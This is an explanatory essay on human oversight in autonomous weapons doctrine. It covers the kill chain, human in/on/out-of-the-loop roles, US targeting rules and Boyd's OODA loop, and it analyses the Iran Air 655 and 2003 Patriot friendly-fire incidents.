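# Human-machine teaming and the OODA loop in autonomous weapons doctrine: how militaries handle operator oversight

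## Who does what between finding a target and striking it

Autonomy in weapons means that software does some of the work of finding, choosing and attacking a target. Armed forces have used limited autonomy in guided missiles and air defences for decades, and more recently they have used artificial intelligence in the staff work that precedes an attack. US rules reserve roles in this work for the operator, who runs the weapon system in use, and the commander, who authorises that use and is accountable for it. Officers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners disagree about how large these human roles should be and whether people can really perform them. Much of the public record comes from the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

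The disagreement is largely about speed. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop) that each side repeats and tries to run better than its opponent. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the hope that military AI will make this loop both faster and better. Those two goals can conflict. As machines complete their part of the cycle faster, each minute a person spends thinking seems a greater disadvantage.

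### One strike through the kill chain

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the invasion of Iraq, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) uses the strike to introduce what soldiers call the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to assessing the result of an attack on it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the May 2026 revision, divides the sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

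Before any target appears, commanders have to decide what matters most and where to look. The Air Force tells them not to task sensors without some idea of what the sensors may collect. Software can then search sensor reports, imagery and intercepted or public information for anything that fits those priorities. The gap it fills most easily is a shortage of analysts. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces had left "a lot of information on the floor" because they didn't have enough analysts.

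Fixing a target means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Air Force staff ask whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle or aircraft it is and, where possible, what its intent is. They can largely answer the first two questions with sensors and identification transponders. They have to infer intent, and may do so from as little as the direction an aircraft is flying. The Baghdad strike probably failed at this step. Saddam survived it, and US troops captured him eight months later, so the report was most likely wrong or out of date when the bombs fell.

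Tracking means keeping sensors on the target without a break. If the sensors lose it, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again. Software is well suited to this work, and Anduril, a US arms company, sells drones in its Altius series that can recognise and follow targets by themselves.

The fourth step, also called "target", requires most of the human judgment. Staff in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air war, choose a weapon and the effect they want from it. They estimate the damage to anything nearby, check the target against the no-strike list, the law and the commander's restrictions, and obtain approval. Software can suggest which unit is best placed to attack, but a person with the proper authority must still approve the attack. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest step. In Baghdad, about 48 of the 60 minutes had passed before the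 bomber turned towards the target.

Who holds the authority to strike depends on the target and on whether the strike was planned in advance. For planned strikes, the authority normally passes to the operators flying the mission once the senior commander has approved the plan. If a target appears suddenly, the commander should delegate the authority to whichever headquarters or aircraft has the best information about the situation, and a crew may need clearance from a controller before it attacks. For certain sensitive targets, the authority may sit above the commander of the whole joint force. The human who decides on a strike can therefore be a general who approved the plan the day before or a pilot looking at the target through a camera.

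In the engage step, the staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the operator, who should receive and understand it. Software can draft and transmit the order in the right format, and the weapon may then guide itself. In the final step, assessment, sensors collect evidence of the strike's effects, and people judge whether it worked and whether to attack again.

The six steps, each of which has a person involved on paper, overlap in practice. When an armed drone finds a target that it can also hit, find and fix may happen almost together, and the U.S. Air Force accepts that the later steps may then go ahead without a lengthy approval process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that planning a day of air sorties in advance takes about 72 hours, while a fleeting target may leave only minutes. The Air Force warns in its doctrine that a compressed decision cycle brings more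 risk, because staff have less time to coordinate and may give less thought to details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack. It also tells commanders to weigh those risks against the harm that a target may do if it gets away, a trade-off that long predates AI.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role in relation to the weapon. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has identified.

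With a *human on the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system, which dates from the 1980s, and the Navy's shipborne Aegis system both work this way in automatic mode. Once operators switch that mode on, the system can engage incoming missiles and aircraft without a separate order for each.

With a *human out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets after launch and nobody needs to step in. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and dives into them. An article of July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, concludes that the Harpy was arguably an autonomous weapon by the US definition, decades before the current debate. (Since 2012 a US directive has used legal categories of its own,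 which match these phrases only roughly.)

The three phrases do not quite form a scale from most control to least, because choosing a target and being able to stop an attack are separate kinds of control. The operator of a fire-and-forget missile has chosen the target but usually cannot call the missile back, while the supervisor of an air-defence battery can halt the firing without having chosen any particular target.

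Autonomy is a property of a function, such as navigating, tracking or selecting a target, so the phrases don't describe a whole machine. A single weapon can perform one function alone and leave another to a person. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated on their own by comparing the ground below with stored maps, but people had picked the destination. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of that directive, accordingly refers to autonomous and semi-autonomous "functions" and to weapons with both modes of operation.

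According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission unaided, and the company has marketed them with an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort, which puts that person in the loop. The same aircraft could operate under either arrangement. A mixture of design and procedure holds it to the stricter one, and users can change the procedure much faster than engineers can change the airframe.

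### The rules that bind an operator

The outermost layer is the law of war, which states make through treaties and settled practice and which binds every armed force. Three of its duties matter most in choosing targets. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. *Precautions* require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

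These duties call for different kinds of judgment. If a program calculates a 90 per cent chance that a truck carries a rocket launcher, that figure helps with distinction but not with deciding whether destroying the launcher justifies the likely deaths in the house next door. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) identifies as a central risk that militaries may come to accept probabilities in place of the qualitative judgments the law demands, which would gradually weaken the protection of civilians. Human Rights Watch campaigns for tighter limits on these weapons, but the point does not depend on its politics.

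A defence department's directives rank below the law. The deputy secretary of defense approved Directive 3000.09, the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which binds the whole department, from the military services to the regional commands. Most of it concerns how the department designs, tests and approves weapons. One paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, but it must notify the defence committees of changes within 30 days.

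Each service adds its own instructions, which are also binding. The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), issued by order of the service's secretary, states on its first page that compliance is mandatory. However, many of its requirements carry a code that specifies who may waive them.

Doctrine is looser: it is the approved account of how a force should fight, and it gives people who have never met a common way of working. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) explains that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US services, publish doctrine for all the services, while the Air Force writes its own at its LeMay Center under the authority of its chief of staff. Doctrine has authority, but a commander may depart from it for good reason and then answers for the choice. Reflecting this latitude, the Air Force's targeting doctrine states that an operator "should"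 understand an engagement order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013) directs US commanders in a multinational force to follow that force's doctrine if the United States has ratified it. Otherwise, they are to follow it where it is consistent with US law and doctrine.

Some of this material is not public. The four services share a tactics manual for sudden targets, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), but its distribution is restricted. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that the department approved new joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, and that the doctrine's larger role for AI became public through internal documents seen by Bloomberg.

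Rules of engagement are binding orders that set out when, where and against whom a force may fight in a given operation. Senior military and civilian leaders issue them, and commanders' staffs help draft them with legal advice. They may be stricter than the law of war but never more permissive. Unit procedures, which come last, are the checklists and standard operating procedures that a unit writes for itself and expects its members to follow. In a US Air Force wing, the senior intelligence officer must use such documents to record how the targeting staff work.

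An operator on shift works from the checklist and the rules of engagement, and has probably not opened the directive in months, if ever. A principle about human judgment reaches the operator only if someone has turned it into training, a screen layout or a checklist item. That step can lag badly. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, published an article on command responsibility and algorithmic targeting that offered five draft unit procedures, because the formal doctrine process had not yet released any.

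### Weapons and decision-support systems

All these rules concern people, but the US directive applies only to weapons. A *decision-support system* is software that proposes targets, priorities or plans but does not release a weapon itself. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It presents information on a digital map, and every US regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

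According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, such systems take in many kinds of data, generate suggestions for each user, let users build their own displays, automate parts of carrying out a decision, give many people the same view of the situation, and pass information directly to other military systems. With Maven, one such system, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003.

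Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. It therefore covers a drone that picks one target for itself, but not a program that proposes hundreds of targets for people to approve. There is a sensible reason for this distinction, since a person can still reject a proposed target before it is struck. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew the same distinction in Task & Purpose, between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues the opposite, that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

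Whether targeting software advises or decides depends a good deal on how the operator handles its proposals. An operator who examines each proposal and rejects some is using the software as an adviser. If the operator approves every proposal within seconds, the software is in effect choosing the targets, regardless of who is officially recorded as choosing them.

This danger is usually called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, even with contrary evidence in front of them.

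Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that this bias, short decision windows and the mismatch between human and machine speed "systematically" turn supervision into rubber-stamping. "Systematically" is a strong word from an advocacy organisation, but the claim can be tested against evidence from accidents, experiments and wars.

More time alone does not ensure a sound decision. The people behind the Baghdad strike had most of an hour, and for part of it they could presumably still have called off the bomber, but they seem to have lacked reliable knowledge of who was in the building. Faster systems may improve that knowledge while taking away the time to question it, and some weapons cannot be stopped once released. A rule that requires a human to decide therefore raises the question of what that person must know, have time for and be able to stop.

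## Boyd's loop and what military doctrine made of it, 1976 to 1997

John Boyd's theory covers both what a decision-maker knows and how much time there is to use that knowledge, though most people remember only the part about time. Boyd flew briefly at the end of the Korean War, taught air combat in Nevada for six years and helped design the F-15 and F-16 fighters. After retiring from the Air Force in 1975, he read military history and science and gave briefings, more than 1,500 of them according to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), an edition of his recorded lectures with commentary. He published almost nothing. His slides passed from hand to hand until Air University Press printed a 1987 set as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). The slides are terse and he never stopped changing them, so readers can easily disagree about what he meant.

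### An essay on mental pictures

Boyd's main essay, *Destruction and Creation* (1976), assumes that people and groups want to improve their "capacity for independent action". It argues that to act well they need mental concepts that match the world, and that they have to keep replacing these concepts because the world changes. The essay does not contain a loop.

Boyd described two operations for doing this. In a "destructive deduction", a person breaks existing concepts into parts and forgets how the parts fit together. In a "creative induction", the person finds connections among the parts, builds a new concept from them, and checks that it is consistent and matches observation. Boyd later illustrated this with a skier, a motorboat, a bicycle and a toy tractor. A person who keeps the skis, outboard motor, handlebars and rubber treads and discards the rest can combine them into a snowmobile.

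The warning in the essay concerns people who skip the destruction. Once a concept works, they stop looking for alternatives and polish the one they have. Boyd argued that such inward-looking refinement eventually makes the mismatch with reality worse. He drew support from three places:

- Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent logical system that includes whole-number arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and cannot prove its own consistency.
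- Werner Heisenberg showed in 1927 that the uncertainty in a particle's velocity, multiplied by the uncertainty in its position, cannot fall below a limit. Boyd gives the limit as Planck's constant divided by the particle's mass.
- By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy (roughly, disorder) tends to increase in a closed system.

Boyd applies these results to human judgment only by analogy, since none of them is about headquarters or pilots. The practical claim that staff who keep improving one picture of the enemy tend to miss whatever it leaves out can stand without the physics.

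### Getting inside the opponent's loop

Boyd also had a more practical source, the flight trials of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, in the early 1970s. He and the mathematician Tom Christie had worked out a way to compare how well different aircraft could manoeuvre at each speed and height. Their calculations predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won easily. Boyd concluded that it could switch from one manoeuvre to another faster, and he called such switches "fast transients".

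In "Patterns of Conflict", a briefing he first drafted in 1977, Boyd extended the idea from aircraft to armies. He argued that a force should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The adversary would then be unable to form mental images that match what is happening.

In a hypothetical example of how this is supposed to work, a defending commander needs 40 minutes to notice an attack, understand it and move the reserve, while the attackers can change direction every 15 minutes. The commander correctly sees them at a bridge and sends the reserve there, but by the time it arrives they have moved to a ford upstream. The troops at the bridge now report that nothing is happening, and reports from the ford could mean the main attack or a feint. The next order will again rest on outdated information.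 After a few rounds of this, Boyd expected such a commander to overreact to some threats, ignore others and lose the confidence of subordinates.

Speed is only one way to produce this effect. Boyd listed rapidity alongside variety, harmony and initiative. He also wanted forces to hide or distort the signals an enemy could observe, and to act in varied and irregular ways. A defender can learn the pattern of an attacker who moves fast but does the same thing each time.

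### The diagram of 1995

The loop's early history is a little unclear. According to a reader's chronology on Slightly East of New's *Bookends* (2016), Boyd spoke in a 1977 interview of an opponent's ability "to observe, decide, and act", and added orientation over the next few years. But *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, on the same site, dates the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" to the mid-1970s at the latest. Boyd first published a drawing of the loop in 1995, in a five-slide briefing called "The Essence of Winning and Losing". His associate Chet Richards, who runs the site, turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic. In *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Richards recalls that they argued mostly about the arrows inside the orientation box.

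The diagram is easiest to follow with a person in it, so take an imaginary radar operator who sees an unknown aircraft.

*Observation* takes in outside information (the radar track), unfolding circumstances (that morning's warning of a possible attack) and feedback from what the operator has already done (an unanswered radio call).

In *orientation*, a person interprets these observations. Boyd gave it five linked elements: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and the analysis and synthesis he had described in 1976. An operator who has spent a week under missile attack may take a track for a threat when a colleague from a civilian control tower would take it for an airliner.

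*Decision* is labeled "hypothesis" and *action* is labeled "test". The operator who concludes that the aircraft is hostile has made a guess, and what happens next will be evidence for or against it. Feedback arrows run from both boxes back to observation.

Two more arrows leave the orientation box, both labelled "implicit guidance and control". One runs back to observation, because what people expect influences where they look and what they notice. The other bypasses the decision box and runs straight to action, because trained people often recognise a situation and respond without stopping to choose. A pilot who sees a missile coming turns hard, and members of a good sports team pass to each other without discussion. Boyd wanted forces to train until they could use this shortcut.

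The shortcut complicates any rule that relies on a human decision, because such a rule assumes a distinct moment when someone weighs the options. A well-drilled crew under attack may have no such moment, and the quality of the action then depends on the training and expectations the crew brought to it. The arrow back to observation also matters, because operators who already believe an attack is under way will tend to notice whatever fits that belief.

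### Trust as a substitute for control

Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop in "Organic Design for Command and Control", a briefing he drafted in 1982 on how a large organisation can act quickly without losing cohesion. He proposed relying on shared understanding, which he called implicit, and cutting down on explicit orders and reports. Leaders and subordinates with similar training and experience will read a situation similarly and need to say less.

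Boyd took much of this from the German army. In "Patterns of Conflict" he cited General Günther Blumentritt, who attributed the freedom of junior German officers to long years of identical training. Boyd concluded that without a common outlook, superiors cannot give subordinates freedom and still keep the effort coherent. He also expected each level of command to have its own loop, with quick loops at the lower levels running inside slower, broader ones above.

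Boyd still thought commanders should check on their subordinates. He quoted at length from the historian Martin van Creveld on Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the war of June 1967. Gavish flew by helicopter from unit to unit because, he said, there was no alternative to looking into a subordinate's eyes. He also listened to his subordinates' radio networks. Once, he corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters, which he could do because he had information that had not passed through that headquarters.

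Boyd eventually replaced the phrase "command and control" with "appreciation and leadership". His case for loose control depends on people who have trained together and can question one another. It does not automatically apply to a machine, which may process the same data as its operator without sharing the operator's understanding of the mission's purpose.

### What the Marines kept, and what others dropped

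The US Marine Corps took up Boyd's ideas more fully than his own service did. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, writes that for five years Boyd taught manoeuvre warfare to every officer on the Marines' Basic Course at Quantico, Virginia. In 1989 General Alfred Gray, the head of the Marine Corps and an ally of Boyd, issued a short manual, *Warfighting*, and told every officer to read and reread it. A later head of the Corps, Charles Krulak, signed a new edition on 20 June 1997. The Marine Corps Association's *MCDP 1 Approved* reports that most of the text carried over with minor revisions. The Marines' online catalogue still lists the 1997 edition as current.

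In *Warfighting* (1997), the Marine Corps widened the meaning of manoeuvre from movement to a better position to any action that creates and exploits an advantage, including a psychological, technological or temporal one. It stressed "maneuver in time", which means operating at a faster tempo than the enemy. A companion manual, *Tactics* (1997), names Boyd and repeats what is recognisably the lesson of the YF-16. It says that speed has military meaning only if a force acts faster than its enemy, and that moving quickly is not enough without rapid changes from one action to the next.

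Elsewhere, military writers simplified the theory. Most officers know it as four boxes in a circle, a diagram that Brown and Osinga say Boyd never drew. In 1994 two US Army officers, Gordon Sullivan and James Dubik, predicted, without mentioning Boyd, that future forces would "decide immediately and act within an hour or less". Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff promised in their policy paper *Joint Vision 2010* that US forces would go through all four steps much faster than their opponents. Cowan, a US Air Force major, went further in the article *Warfighting Brought to You by*, writing that "victory is certain" if a force can manoeuvre quickly enough to prevent effective countermoves. INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, criticised the slogan "the shorter OODA loop always wins" as an oversimplification of Boyd.

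Treating the loop as four steps to be done quickly is an oversimplification, but Boyd helped to create it. He put faster tempo near the front of his best-known briefing, and Slightly East of New notes that as late as 1989 he was still describing the loop as four steps in a line. People who took a message about speed from his lectures had good reason to. The four-box version was also easy to teach and fitted what the Pentagon wanted to buy, since faster sensors and networks are much easier to buy than better judgment.

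### How good is the theory?

Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote his doctorate on Boyd, offers the fullest defence. He argues in his introduction to the lectures that Boyd's real subject was adaptation, which meant continuing to adjust to events while preventing the enemy from doing so. Tempo is therefore relative and should vary, because an enemy can learn a constant fast rhythm. Osinga thinks the rapid-loop idea holds best in tactical combat. He finds that at the strategic level Boyd relied much more on isolating an opponent, breaking up alliances and undermining trust.

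Osinga also concludes that a force needs people of varied backgrounds who can offer competing interpretations, because a force with only one way of interpreting events is predictable and easily fooled. This variety makes it harder to maintain the common outlook that allows quick, quiet cooperation. Boyd wanted both, and it is hard to see how a commander would know when there was enough of either.

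Critics object to the theory's foundations. Osinga reports that J. P. Storr, a British officer, denied that OODA loops exist, arguing that real headquarters run many decision processes at once. Boyd's nested loops partly answer this objection. James Hasik complained that Boyd's borrowings from physics were argument by analogy and "pseudoscience". Other critics say that Boyd chose historical cases that suited him and never tested the loop as a hypothesis. Osinga concedes that the history is selective and that the work does not meet the standards of social science.

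Boyd's own account weakens the charge that he simply generalised from dogfights over Korea. When the historian Roger Spiller made a similar criticism in the early 1980s, Boyd wrote "No" in the margin and traced the loop to the YF-16 and YF-17 tests. Ian Brown, Osinga's co-author, thinks this settles the matter, but it settles only where Boyd said the idea came from. Boyd also put the American F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15 on a slide of examples, so Korea remains part of his evidence.

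The air war over Korea is weak evidence for Boyd's loop. The Americans had better training and a better view from the cockpit, as well as an aircraft that changed manoeuvre quickly, and nobody can tell from the number of aircraft shot down how much each advantage contributed. Hammond gives the American kill ratio as 10 to 1 in Korea and closer to 1 to 1 in Vietnam, where the aircraft, missiles and tactics were all different.

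The objection that the theory is too broad to test seems to me the most serious one, and Osinga's richer reading strengthens it. A lost battle can refute the claim that the faster side wins. But once orientation, variety and morale also count, a defender of the theory can explain any defeat of the faster side by saying that its orientation was poor. Boyd's diagram is still useful for finding where a decision went wrong, but a commander cannot use it to work out how much accuracy to give up for a faster cycle.

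### When software speeds up part of the loop

That trade becomes pressing when machines take over some of the steps. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) described the conventional view that teams of people and AI would act faster than their opponents and gain decisive advantages. The invented figures below illustrate what happens to the person in such a team.

| Step | Without software | With software |
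|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | 600 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Decide | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Act | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Whole cycle | 690 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Share spent deciding | 9% | 60% |

The person's decision takes as long as before, but it has gone from a minor part of the cycle to the largest. Before the software, halving the decision time would have saved 30 seconds out of 690, or about 4 per cent, and few commanders would have thought that worth the risk. With the software, the same 30 seconds is 30 per cent of the cycle. Removing the decision would cut the cycle from 100 seconds to 40, making it two and a half times as fast. An engineer looking for the next improvement will therefore look first at the human step, and so will a commander who fears that the enemy has already removed it. The same pressure to shorten or remove the human decision recurs in later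 doctrines of machine-speed decision and in accounts of targeting in the 2026 Iran war.

The table also does not show that the person deciding may know less in the fast cycle. In the slow cycle, someone who decided in 60 seconds might have spent the previous ten minutes helping to build the picture of the situation, and would know which reports were doubtful and what the staff had argued about. In the fast cycle, that person receives a finished picture and has a minute to accept or reject it. An equally informed decision would therefore take more time than before.

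In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), the strategy scholar James Johnson argues that AI cannot reliably complement, let alone replace, human understanding of the strategic environment, and that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement more important. In a shorter essay, *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*, he predicts that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will blur. Johnson's doubts about capability date from 2022, and AI has improved a great deal since then. They also concern strategy, so they have little bearing on whether software can classify a radar track. His prediction about blurring has held up better, because more capable software will do more of the orientation before anyone sees the result.

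If that orientation is wrong, acting faster gains nothing. Suppose one cycle in 20 rests on a false picture, whoever produces it. At 690 seconds a cycle, the force acts on a false picture about once every four hours. At 100 seconds, it does so nearly twice an hour. It also completes more sound cycles, and may discover its mistakes sooner. But this helps only if feedback can contradict the original picture and somebody can still reverse the action. If the software has mislabelled a house as a headquarters, for example, the force may record an image of the ruins as a destroyed headquarters.

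## Operators and automatic air defences, 1988 to 2005

Air-defence crews were among the first people to work beside a machine that could run the whole cycle, from spotting a target to firing at it, without them. Armed forces automated ships and missile batteries early because an incoming missile leaves so little time to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a radar detects a missile 100 km away, closing at 1,500 metres a second. The missile will arrive in about 67 seconds. If tracking it and flying an interceptor out to meet it take 40 seconds, a person has about 27 seconds to decide whether to fire. If the radar first detects the missile at 60 km, the person has no time to decide.

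Software can also recognise missiles more easily than most targets, because they fly fast, on fairly predictable paths, towards the ship or base the system is guarding. Few harmless objects behave like that, but the aircraft involved in the accidents of 1988 and 2003 did, or seemed to.

### What the operator can do in each mode

Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that fires at missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship. Americans for Responsible Innovation groups it with Aegis and Patriot. In automatic mode, it too searches for targets, tracks them and fires on its own, unless the operator has set it to "hold fire".

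Aegis connects a warship's radar to its missiles, and the crew can automate it in stages by entering rules in advance, which the Navy confusingly calls doctrines. One rule makes the system query the transponder of any aircraft in a given area. Another labels aircraft as friendly, unknown or hostile according to their position, speed and course. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares these settings with Patriot's and finds that the two systems work in much the same way.

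| Division of work | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the target | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies the target and a person fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Software identifies the target and fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement |

Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight. But in automatic mode they have few other ways to influence an engagement, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. One of the contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few objects at that altitude are friendly, but Patriot works lower down, among airliners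 and the defenders' own aircraft. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles.

### Iran Air 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, an automated air defence system, but people fired the missiles. A missile supervisor pressed the button to authorise firing, and the captain, Will Rogers, turned the key. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second what the radar was tracking. His report is in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing* (1988).

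The Airbus took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17 local time, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes had been firing on Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The ship's radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away and approaching.

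About three minutes later, the sailor responsible for identification reported a possible F-14. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Airbus sent only a civilian code throughout its flight. The sailor had selected the Airbus as it left the runway, but the IFF equipment did not follow a selected aircraft automatically and kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator then put an F-14 label on the large screens in front of the captain.

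One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Rogers had said he would engage at 20 nautical miles, but he held his fire at that range. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the operator who coordinated tactical information began to report that it was descending. The tapes show it climbing steadily past 12,000 feet. The large screens could not display altitude, so anyone checking it had to read a number on a smaller display at their own console. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had one of these displays directly in front of him but passed the report on without checking it. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

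Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. He had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. The first missile hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, 7 minutes and 8 seconds after the radar had detected the plane.

The Vincennes had sent repeated warnings. Those on the civilian distress frequency addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course and speed. Fogarty recommended that ships also read out the transponder code so that pilots would know the warning was meant for them. He thought the Airbus pilot was probably not listening to that frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.

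Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. He thought that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack make the evidence fit that expectation. Boyd's model would predict this, because in it orientation shapes observation. Fogarty also held Iran partly responsible because it let an airliner fly over a battle, and he recommended no discipline for anyone on the ship.

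The officers who reviewed his report disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not decided the outcome, because without it the aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and approaching. He saw "no other prudent or responsible course" for Rogers.

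Evidence from another American ship makes that hard to accept. The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, followed the same aircraft and in the same few minutes correctly judged it no threat, partly because it was emitting no military radar signals and an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. His task was easier, since his ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was going to pass it by.

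Another explanation of the false report would put more of the blame on the machine. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy jet that was descending towards a carrier. When Rogers asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the Navy jet. A small airport's website is weak evidence, but Fogarty's timeline contains something similar. Shortly before the launch, an operator on the Vincennes briefly called up the old number and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although the Airbus was flying at about 383. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the new number, but that does not rule out a mistake over the old one.

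### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing both airmen. Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misreported what their system was showing, the Patriot crew believed a display that was wrong. It showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system queried the target's transponder and got no reply, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

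The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board, which spread the blame widely:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
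- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, when the board thought they should have fitted the known threat from Iraq.
- The return route that planners had set for the aircraft did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

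After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In the next accident, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, who was supervising several batteries from battalion headquarters, told them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names Lieutenant Nathan White as one of those killed in the Patriot incidents.

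An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, and that he either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby procedure was certainly a poor safeguard, because an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, and the person giving it could not tell this from the wording.

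In the remaining incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter. The pilot, who presumably had a cockpit warning and little time to question it, mistook the battery for an enemy missile site.

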